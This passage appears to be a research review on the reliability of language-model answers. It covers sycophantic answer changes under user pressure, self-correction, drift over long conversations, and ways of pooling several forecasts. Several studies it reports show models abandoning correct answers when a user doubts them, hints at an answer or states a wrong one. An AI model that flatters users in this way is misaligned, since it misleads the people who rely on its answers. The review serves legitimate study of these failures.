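A model that resists one leading phrase may still be swayed by the user's preferences. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models for yes-or-no opinions on everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat. On average, the models agreed with 48% of neutral questions ("Is Luna the better choice?"), 41% of statements ending in "right?" and 68% of those ending in "maybe?". Newer models tended to resist "right?" more than older ones. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement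 rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points across all of them.

Parikh also found that the result depends on the neutral question used. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", which drew 71% agreement, the matching statement with "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points instead of 7. When the neutral question included both names, the average effect was close to zero.

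Arguments can also change models' answers without social pressure. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, each model answered the question and, if it was right, read its own argument for a wrong option. GPT-5.1 then abandoned 23% of its correct answers, and the other models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of theirs. The argument probably contained little that the model didn't already know, because the model had written it. Telling GPT-5.1 that the argument was its own raised its rate to 30%. The team had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them easier to persuade.

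### Errors that survive a fresh start

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates what the user does, such as doubting or agreeing, from any answer the user supplies. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions, and it got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways, changing only the user's second message.

| User's second message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers broken (of 119) |
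|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is correct | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer seems wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Expressing doubt without suggesting an answer turned about six times as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. When the user stated an answer, the model tended to move towards it whether it was right or wrong, and adding an objection strengthened this effect only a little or even weakened it. When the stated answer was right, most of the apparent changes from right to wrong were scoring errors. The request to answer again also told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which may have discouraged corrections. But a shorter request without that warning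 led to only four corrections and 12 new errors.

The model corrected none of its 81 errors when first asked to answer again, so Tran tried other methods on the same questions. Further requests corrected two errors by the fifth turn, and a fresh chat corrected none. Offering the option to abstain also corrected none. The model abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly. Telling the model the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the wording.

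The fresh-chat result is less surprising than it sounds because Tran ran the model at temperature zero, so the same question in a new chat should nearly always get the same answer. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with random sampling, although a majority vote over several samples would not help if the model's most common answer is wrong.

Tran fixed the procedure in advance, then repeated the test on more Qwen errors and on three other open models. Under the planned scoring, messages without an answer each repaired fewer than 15% of the errors in every model, while stating the correct answer repaired between 71% and 94%. The figures for Mistral-7B are too high because it sometimes named the correct answer only to reject it. A closer reading put its repair rate at 25% to 55%.

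A hint steers the answer. If the official suggests 5% and the model then says 5%, its agreement is very weak support for that number. Starting a new chat removes the user's hints and the model's earlier replies, which can help with the problems in the previous section, but it doesn't correct a persistent error or supply knowledge that the model lacks.

Outside evidence can correct persistent errors. Tran gave four models one sentence from documents retrieved for each question. The best-ranked sentence that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the persistent errors, while the best-ranked sentence without it corrected at most 12%, or 16% under a different scoring method. On questions the models had previously answered correctly, sentences without the answer cut accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%. No document contains the answer for a judgment such as the hospital's risk, so these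 results don't show how well a model would use indirect evidence to make one.

The models in these tests were small by current standards (3 to 32 billion parameters), and most of the questions had short factual answers. Tran did not test whether step-by-step reasoning would fix the persistent errors. Expressing doubt may help more when a model can work the answer out again. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation after pushback, and it gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing new work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

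### What happens to confidence

A user might hope that the model's confidence would show whether a changed answer is better. Tran tracked four measures of confidence through the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B:

- Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is.
- Likelihood is the typical probability the model gives to each token of its answer.
- The probe is a simple classifier that Tran trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether its first answers were right, and then kept fixed.
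- P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true or false.

The table shows the average change in each measure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| User's second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
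| Objects and states the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

In the last row, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 84.5% while stated confidence fell. When the user simply asked again, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong. Tran concludes that in this model the probe follows the answer the model keeps, whether or not that answer is true. On questions the probe had not seen in training, this result held for Qwen2.5-7B, had some support in Llama-3-8B, and did not hold for four other models.

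The measures also differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. A standard score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After the user pushed a wrong answer, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.63 for likelihood and stayed at about 0.86 for P(True). It rose from 0.56 to 0.73 for stated confidence, although the confidence the model stated was still well below its actual accuracy.

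The exact pattern is specific to Qwen2.5-7B, but the measures also disagreed in the other models Tran checked. A drop in stated confidence after pushback is therefore weak evidence that the answer has become less reliable.

### Drift as text accumulates

In a longer conversation, a user can repeat the same pressure. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that in three small open models, a wrong opinion stated over several rounds changed more answers than the same kind of opinion stated once.

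Text can also change a model's answers when nobody is pressing for a particular one. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between opposing positions, had them complete a long task, and then asked the same questions again. In the debate task, two models argued opposing sides for ten rounds. In the persuasion task, one model tried to convince the other. In the remaining tasks, models read long texts or researched a topic on the web. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed. The persuasion column is for arguments based on information.

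| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

These figures measure changes in a model's position, which are not necessarily errors. The debate and persuasion questions were moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns, chosen partly because models disagree about them. Most have no agreed answer, so a model that changes its position after a good argument may have improved it. The reading and research questions were about politics, so the gap between debate and research may partly reflect the different topics. The figures therefore don't establish that debate makes GPT-5 thirty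 times less reliable than research does.

Geng and colleagues also tested the models' actions, for example by giving them tools whose use implied a position. In the persuasion task, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while the models' choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on. A model whose stated view has stabilized may therefore still act differently later in the conversation.

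Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift tends to level off. They tested three open models on conversations of about eight to ten turns. In one task, a model had to keep to a formal style while the user asked for increasingly informal text. In another, it played a customer with a fixed goal. At each turn, the team compared the model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. They describe the difference between them, *D*, as

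*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + noise − the effect of any reminder,

where *g* is the systematic push from one turn to the next. If *g* is positive when *D* is small and negative when *D* is large, *D* settles around a stable level. The measured differences stayed within a fairly narrow range, and restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the estimated stable level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6.

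Ten turns is a short time to establish that drift reaches a stable level. The team's estimate also relies on large differences tending to shrink at the next turn, and random measurement noise would produce some of that shrinkage. Even if drift levels off, the remaining difference may be large. In the style task, the two Llama models settled at differences of about 15 and 17.5, compared with 0.7 for GPT-4.1 itself.

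The two studies are compatible, since Geng and colleagues measured how far positions moved under argument, while Dongre and colleagues measured how closely models kept to a goal. Neither measured whether forecasts become less accurate as a conversation gets longer. Even a short conversation may still shift a model's stated position, because much of the movement came early. Reminding the model of the original question is an easy precaution.

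### When the model should move

A model that never changed its answers would pass every test of resistance to false objections, but it would be useless to someone with new information, such as the official who knew about the two-step logins.

Even an objection without reasons can be evidence if the user objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the user objects to 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. An objection lowers the odds that the answer is right from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.9 = 1.33, which is a 57% chance. The model should keep the answer but sound less sure. If the user objects to only 10% of right answers, the chance falls to 31%, and the model should look for another answer. If the user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question is not evidence, and the model should change neither its answer nor its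 confidence.

A model usually can't tell which kind of user it is dealing with, but it can often check the answer. The student's claim in the truss test would be strong evidence if true, since professors and answer keys are usually right. The model was still wrong to reject the solution, because it could work through it and had already solved the same problem.

Training can make models firmer. Laban's team trained one small model on artificial conversations, which reduced its loss of accuracy in the FlipFlop experiment by 60%. But a firmer model may also fail to change its answer when there is good reason to. In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) found a similar trade-off in seven older models that had to keep track of a user's changing opinions over many sessions. The models that adapted most to the user were bad at resisting drift, while those that stuck most closely to facts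 missed legitimate changes.

For a probability, the official can separate the effect of evidence from that of opinion by again comparing two groups of fresh instances. This time, the official gives both groups all the evidence but tells only the second that 12% seems high. If the second group's median is lower, the opinion has moved the estimate, and the official should use the first group's median.

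## Asking a model to check its own answer

When a user asks a model to check its estimate without offering new facts or an opinion, the model revises its answer using only the original question and its own earlier text. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. Software can also run the check automatically, so that the user sees only the revised answer.

The usual procedure has three steps. The model answers the question, is prompted to review its answer and report any problems, and is then given the question again along with the answer and the critique. The last two steps can be repeated, so the procedure needs a stopping rule. It can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the model finds nothing more to fix, or when something outside the model confirms the answer.

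### Early gains and the stopping rule

In 2023, several teams reported that models improved their answers by criticising them. In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues had a model write feedback on its output and then revise it. The score rose from 44 to 67 on a writing task that required including a list of given concepts. Kim and colleagues reported gains of about 7% on school arithmetic and 15% on common-sense questions.

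Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced Kim's gains to the stopping rule. The software had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising once they matched, so revision could never make a right answer wrong. Huang's team ran up to two rounds with this rule, then two rounds in which the model itself decided whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

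| Model and questions | First answer | Stopping when right | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The stopping rule alone can produce large gains. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program that picked an untried option at random after each wrong answer would correct half the errors within two rounds. This would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88%, nearly as high as GPT-3.5 reached by revising its own answers under the same rule.

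Reitich worked out what GPT-4's arithmetic totals imply about individual answers. With the stopping rule, the number right rose from 191 to 195 out of 200, so GPT-4 must have corrected four wrong answers and made no right ones wrong. Without the rule, the number right fell from 191 to 183 after one round. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so GPT-4 must have made between 8 and 17 right answers wrong, but the totals don't show whether it corrected any.

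Self-Refine's gain came instead from a feedback prompt that described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and revising them lowered the score to 75.1.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" concludes that models can't reliably judge whether their own reasoning is correct. It also suggests that a good first prompt already gets about the best answer a model can give, so asking for criticism adds no useful information and may push the model towards a different answer. GPT-3.5 changed many right answers on the paper's common-sense questions, where the wrong options often sound plausible.

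### Results with newer models

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared how models and people revise their answers. One task was to read a film review and estimate the reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. This is closer to the hospital estimate than an arithmetic problem is. After seeing their first ratings again, all five main models became less accurate, and their mean squared error rose by 5% to 29%. They were also less accurate than when they rated the review a second time without seeing the first rating. The prompt had asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier rating, and a more neutral prompt reduced the loss of accuracy but did not remove it.

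The human raters reduced their error by 18% on average. But they had started out less accurate than the models, and after both revised their ratings, they were about equally accurate.

On multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, revision made little difference. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.1%, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did no better by revising its answer than by answering the question again. Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't become less uncertain about which answer is right by rereading its own answer, because rereading adds no outside information.

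That argument overlooks the computation a second pass can do to work out something the question already implies. This is especially useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested such a case in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), where models had to choose true or false for each variable to make a logical formula true. All five models improved. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, as it corrected almost three quarters of its wrong answers without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

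When asked to check its answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12% of its wrong answers but changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose slightly, from 11% to 13.5%, because so few of its original answers were right. In another set of reasoning tasks, Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easily answers could be checked. Self-correction tended to help more on tasks with higher ratings. It helped little or did harm on tasks that scored low for both checkability and reasoning, such as recommending films. A forecast is also hard to check, because the model can recheck its arithmetic but not whether 7% is the right risk for the hospital.

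Zhang's tests of 29 open models gave similarly mixed results. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Revision did help some reasoning models. For example, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected 40% of its wrong answers on causal inference and made 3% of its right ones wrong, which raised its accuracy by 11 points from 67%.

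The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang compared five instructions on the reading questions, using 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, but a neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and stronger encouragement to change the answer made more correct answers wrong than it corrected.

Some reported gains may only reflect the scoring problem mentioned earlier, in which software can read a model's second answer but not its first. *The Calibration Floor* reports five tests of two large models in which accuracy appeared to rise by as much as 27.5 points after revision. When the software could read both answers, the net change was zero in all five tests.

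Stronger models may also gain less from checking their own answers because their remaining errors are harder to find. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) classified 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. A model may fix a multiplication slip by repeating the calculation, but it will often repeat a misunderstanding of the problem.

*MedPhysBench* (2026) tested models on calculating machine settings for radiotherapy in cases that required a correction for distance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. When it checked 20 worksheets containing the same error, it accepted 17, and in five cases it said that no correction was needed. A model that knew the rule could still miss errors. Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all its own calculations and noticed that it was missing from all 20 faulty worksheets.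 But in a separate test, where it checked a colleague's results by recalculating them, it accepted 6 of 20 wrong ones. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rejected all 20.

The models were checking prepared work rather than their own earlier replies, but the same problem arises in self-correction. A false belief that affects a model's answer will probably affect its check too. Huang and colleagues' finding is therefore too strong as a general rule for newer models, but it still holds for many answers that are hard to verify.

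### Repeating the check

If one check doesn't settle the matter, the official might ask for several. As noted earlier, accuracy settles at a limit if the repair and break rates stay fixed. It stops changing when the share of answers being repaired equals the share being broken:

(1 − *a*)*r* = *ab*, which gives *a* = *r*/(*r* + *b*).

Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − *r* − *b*. With *r* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05, the limit is 0.67 and the distance shrinks by 15% a round, whatever the starting accuracy:

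| Rounds | Starting at 0.90 | Starting at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.440 |
| 5 | 0.770 | 0.548 |
| 10 | 0.713 | 0.614 |
| 20 | 0.676 | 0.656 |

The limit equals the threshold for a single turn, so a model that starts above it loses accuracy with every round.

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), He, Ramachandran and colleagues tested whether repeated questioning can be modeled as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state (here, a right or wrong answer) depends only on the present one. After each first answer, they sent one of three follow-ups nine times in a row, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". The last two express doubt, so "Think again" comes closest to a plain request for a check. Using 80% of the questions, they estimated how often wrong answers became right (the repair rate) and right answers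 became wrong (the break rate), then used those rates to predict accuracy on the rest.

In a second version, they sent five follow-ups, each with the question reworded, and let the models reason step by step. The table shows the "Think again" results as percentages, except for the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Model and test | First answer | Lowest later accuracy | Predicted long-run change |
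|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics | 40.7 | 30.1 | −9.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, mathematics | 30.3 | 24.6 | −4.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, mathematics, reworded | 81.6 | 72.5 | −12.7 |
| GPT-4o, general knowledge, reworded | 88.6 | 86.1 | −2.5 |

He and colleagues give no table of the repair and break rates, but the long-run accuracy determines their ratio. Gemini's predicted long-run accuracy was about 31%, which means that its break rate was roughly 2.2 times its repair rate. Claude's was about 69%, so its repair rate was roughly 2.2 times its break rate. Claude still lost accuracy because it started at 82%, above its predicted long-run level.

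The predicted accuracy at the tenth turn was off by 3.8 points for Gemini and 0.4 for GPT-4.1-nano. Gemini's error is large compared with the fall in accuracy being predicted. Both models could reply only with a letter, so they could not rework the problem in writing. The phrase "Think again" may also have suggested that the answer was wrong. When the team repeated 500 questions to Gemini without the phrase, accuracy changed by less than 3 points.

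On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% accuracy and gained roughly 2 points over repeated questioning. He et al. suggest that random switching could explain this, since a model with very few right answers can improve even by guessing.

Yang and colleagues found a better fit over five rounds. They used the rates from a single round to predict accuracy in later rounds for eight older models, and the predictions closely matched the observed accuracy. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, accuracy still converged on the same value. But their setup made constant rates more likely, because the model saw only its latest answer in each round, not the whole conversation.

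The repair rate can also change between rounds because some errors are easier to repair than others. Suppose a model has 200 wrong answers, half with a 20% chance of repair in each round and half with none. It repairs 20 in the first round, a rate of 10%. Only 80 of the remaining 180 can be repaired, so the rate falls to 8.9% in the second round and keeps falling in later ones. Tao and colleagues tried up to five passes and found almost no further gain after the first.

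### Feedback from outside the model

Outside feedback can improve revision by protecting right answers and helping the model repair wrong ones. If a perfect checker approves every right answer and rejects every wrong one, revision never makes a right answer wrong. Accuracy then approaches 100% over repeated rounds, provided that every wrong answer has some chance of being repaired.

Tao and colleagues measured the two effects separately by telling models only whether their first answers were right or wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy on the mathematical reasoning questions rose from 80.1% to 86.5%. The feedback helped partly by identifying which answers to keep, and all five models kept at least 97% of their right answers. GPT-4o corrected only 33% of its wrong answers, the rate it would achieve by guessing among the three remaining options. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41%, and Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large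 each corrected only 17%.

More detailed feedback can show a model what it got wrong. In an example from *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model had to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 so that no two neighbours had a product above 20. It answered 28 because it had wrongly ruled out placing 6 next to 1. Two other correction methods left the answer at 28. A program that listed every arrangement found 56, and the model used that result to find the missing cases. The program's count didn't depend on the model's faulty argument, so it could expose an error that the model would probably have repeated.

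A test or a retrieved document can also help a model correct its errors. In Tran's experiment, described in the previous section, giving the model a sentence containing the answer corrected most of the errors that remained after repeated questioning. Agents that operate a computer get feedback from the results of their actions, and *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that they recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors. That study had no comparison without feedback, so it doesn't show how many of the recoveries were due to the feedback.

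Models don't always fix their mistakes, even when they get good feedback. *CCTU* (2026) gave models detailed feedback when they broke rules about using software tools. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, but OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%.

The feedback can also be wrong. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), models diagnosed industrial faults with advice from a specialised tool. When the tool was wrong and the model had been right, Claude Sonnet 5 kept its correct diagnosis only 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 always kept its correct diagnosis in these cases, but it never accepted a correction when the tool was right.

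Outside checks can improve parts of the estimate, although none can establish whether 7% is right. A calculator can convert a six-year attack rate into a yearly one, a document can show whether two-step logins cover every account, and a security test can show whether the old scanners are exposed. The official should add these results to the evidence and ask for a new estimate in a fresh conversation.

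### Longer reasoning before the first answer

Reasoning models often check their work along the way, before they reply. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that checking and reconsidering often made up about a third of the steps on mathematics problems. Models didn't reliably check more on harder problems.

Much of this checking comes after the model has reached an answer. *First Try Matters* (2025), also on mathematics, compared the first answer in the reasoning with the final one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. On harder problems, models used more tokens before their first answer. Reasoning that leads to an answer may therefore help more than rechecking it, although this comparison doesn't measure what would happen if the models reasoned for less time.

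*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit in DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering. The checks corrected only five failed answers, all of them formatting fixes.

When longer reasoning corrects an error, the correction often lasts. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) sampled the answers of two models after every 256 tokens of reasoning. Once an answer had changed from wrong to right, it stayed right at the next four checkpoints more than 80% of the time. But some of these corrections may only have changed how the model reported its answer. In a sample of 100 wrong answers from the DeepSeek model, the reasoning already contained the right answer in 24 cases.

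Longer reasoning can also entrench a mistake. In the *CCTU* tests, turning on thinking mode helped Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 correct their violations, but it made some other models worse. *CCTU* attributes this to some models committing more firmly to a wrong approach as they reasoned.

These results come from mathematics and tool use, where answers can be clearly marked right or wrong. For a forecast, extra reasoning might help a model think of more relevant facts or lead it to build a more elaborate case for its first guess. The official's staff could test this by comparing the same model's Brier scores at low and high reasoning settings, using past questions whose outcomes it could not have seen in training.

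## Combining answers given independently

Asking the same question in several fresh conversations keeps earlier replies and the user's opinions out of the context, but it leaves the user with several answers to combine. Averaging them reduces only random error, so the number of answers worth collecting depends on how much of their error they share.

### When more answers stop helping

Suppose that, across many questions, each answer's error has variance *s*², and the errors of any two answers have correlation *c*. The variance of the mean of *n* answers adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divides by *n*²:

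[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*cs*²]/*n*² = *s*²[*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*].

As *n* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but *c* does not change. The table shows the typical error of the mean when a single answer has a typical error of 10 percentage points.

| Answers | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.2 | *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
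| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 7.8 |

With a correlation *c* of 0.6, ten answers cut the error from 10 points to 8, and another ninety cut it by only 0.2 more. However many answers the official collects, they are worth at most 1/*c* independent ones, or about 1.7 here.

Under the Brier score, the average score of the individual forecasts on any question exactly equals the score of their mean plus the variance of the forecasts. The mean therefore never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, though it can score worse than the best one. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, warns against reading this as advice to make a crowd more varied. A change that spreads the forecasts out may also make the individual forecasts worse, and the rule doesn't determine which effect is larger.

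### Five ways to pool probabilities

- The mean adds the probabilities and divides by their number.
- The median takes the middle one.
- The log-odds average converts each probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), takes the mean, and converts the result back to a probability.
- Extremizing multiplies the averaged log-odds by a factor above 1, which pushes the result away from 50%.
- Performance weighting gives more weight to forecasters with better records.

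Suppose five forecasts are 0.60, 0.70, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. Their log-odds are 0.41, 0.85, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.94. The mean is 1.29, which converts to a probability of 0.78. Multiplying 1.29 by 1.5 gives 1.93, which converts to 0.87. For performance weighting, suppose the forecaster who said 0.95 has earned a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.15 each.

| Rule | Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, it doesn't |
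|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.563 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Log-odds average | 0.78 | 0.047 | 0.614 | 0.24 | 1.53 |
| Performance weighting | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Extremized by 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.016 | 0.762 | 0.14 | 2.06 |

A single outcome can't show which rule is best, because the highest forecast scores best whenever the event happens. Over many questions like this one, the extremized forecast (0.87) has a better Brier score than the mean (0.75) only if the event happens more than 81% of the time, the midpoint of the two.

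The rules also react differently to an outlier. If the last forecaster had said 0.999 instead of 0.95, the median would stay at 0.70 and the mean would rise to 0.76, but the log-odds average would jump to 0.89. A single forecast of 0 or 1 among less extreme ones would force the log-odds average to that same value, so anyone using it needs to cap the forecasts first.

When events are rare, the choice of rule for combining answers can matter more than anything else. Suppose five models estimate the hospital's risk at 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The mean is 5.9%, the median is 3%, the log-odds average is 2.8% and the extremized estimate is 0.5%.

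The classic argument for extremizing is that forecasters know different things. If five people start from 50% and each has separate evidence that justifies 70%, someone with all the evidence should say 98.6%, because the odds multiply. If all five reached 70% by reading the same report, the right answer is still 70%. Ten instances of one model that read the same two pages on the hospital are much closer to the second case.

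Extremizing can also correct for hedging. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They report that language models tend to pull their forecasts towards 50%, for example giving 60% where 85% would be right. They correct this with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, both fitted to past questions, and they show that it is a general form of extremizing.

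Douven, by contrast, found that bolder pooling made forecasts worse. He asked 15 models, without web search, about 94 prediction-market questions that resolved after their training data ended. For the ten larger models, the mean had a Brier score of 0.312, the median 0.343 and the log-odds average 0.360, all worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. These models' forecasts were more confident than their information justified, and extremizing would have worsened the scores further.

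The best correction depends on the models and the information they have. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found no clear gain from Platt scaling with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The official has no resolved hospital questions to fit a correction factor to, so the plain mean or median is safer.

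### Samples, wordings and models

The easiest panel to assemble is one model sampled repeatedly. For questions with a single right answer, researchers have the model reason its way to an answer several times and take the most common one, a method called self-consistency. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of samples, a majority of 11 samples is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If it is right in only 40% of samples, those figures fall to 25% and 2%. Voting therefore can't remove errors that the model repeats in most fresh chats.

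Murphy's system searched the web and forecast each of 400 questions in several separate runs. Accuracy improved as he averaged the forecasts from more runs, and averaging log-odds worked slightly better than averaging probabilities.

One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. The five runs found different evidence, and their probabilities averaged 0.57. Only one run properly accounted for the site's static map images, which are slow to update. Its probability was 0.28, and the answer was no. The mean was less accurate than the best run's forecast, but nobody could have known beforehand which run to trust.

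Murphy also had the model keep a structured summary of its evidence as it searched. On market questions, this cut the typical spread between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs from 0.094 to 0.030. By the rule for Brier scores above, this smaller spread means that averaging many runs could improve the score by only about 0.001, compared with about 0.009 without the summary.

Rewording the prompt averages out the effect of wording as well, and using different base models averages out some of each model's own bias. Suppose that the choice of model, the wording and the sampling contribute independent errors of 6, 4 and 4 percentage points, and the official can afford twelve calls:

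| How the official uses twelve calls | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|
| One model, one wording | 7.3 |
| One model, twelve wordings | 6.2 |
| Four models, three wordings each | 3.4 |

These inputs are invented, and the last row assumes that different models make unrelated errors. If the models' own errors have a correlation of 0.6, that row's figure rises from 3.4 to 5.3.

### How often different models make the same mistake

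*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes, using existing test results. Among 71 models that had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

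Models from the same company or with the same architecture made the same errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Answers from the best models of several companies are therefore less independent than one might expect from models with different makers.

Correlated errors make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is wrong about 2% of the time. If instead they are both wrong on 12% of questions, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, an answer they agree on is wrong about 9% of the time.

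Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, which is closer to a judgment. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, all 20 models together provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because any quirk in the human ratings looks like an error that all the models share.

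Faulty answer keys have the same effect on multiple-choice tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On one of these questions, all 37 chose the same wrong answer. The paper attributes some of this agreement to mistakes in the test.

When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting can't identify which one. The best model's advantage is slightly overstated because it was selected using the same questions.

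Whether a weaker forecaster improves the average depends on its accuracy and on how strongly its errors correlate with the others'. Suppose one forecaster has a typical error of 10 points and another has 15. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the plain average has an error of 9.8 points, slightly better than the stronger forecaster alone. At 0.8, the average has an error of 11.9 points, and the weaker forecaster should get a small negative weight, so that a higher forecast from it slightly lowers the combined estimate. Alur and colleagues found a benefit from combining forecasts on a set of 1,610 questions, where their system was less accurate than prediction-market prices but the two together were more accurate than the prices alone.

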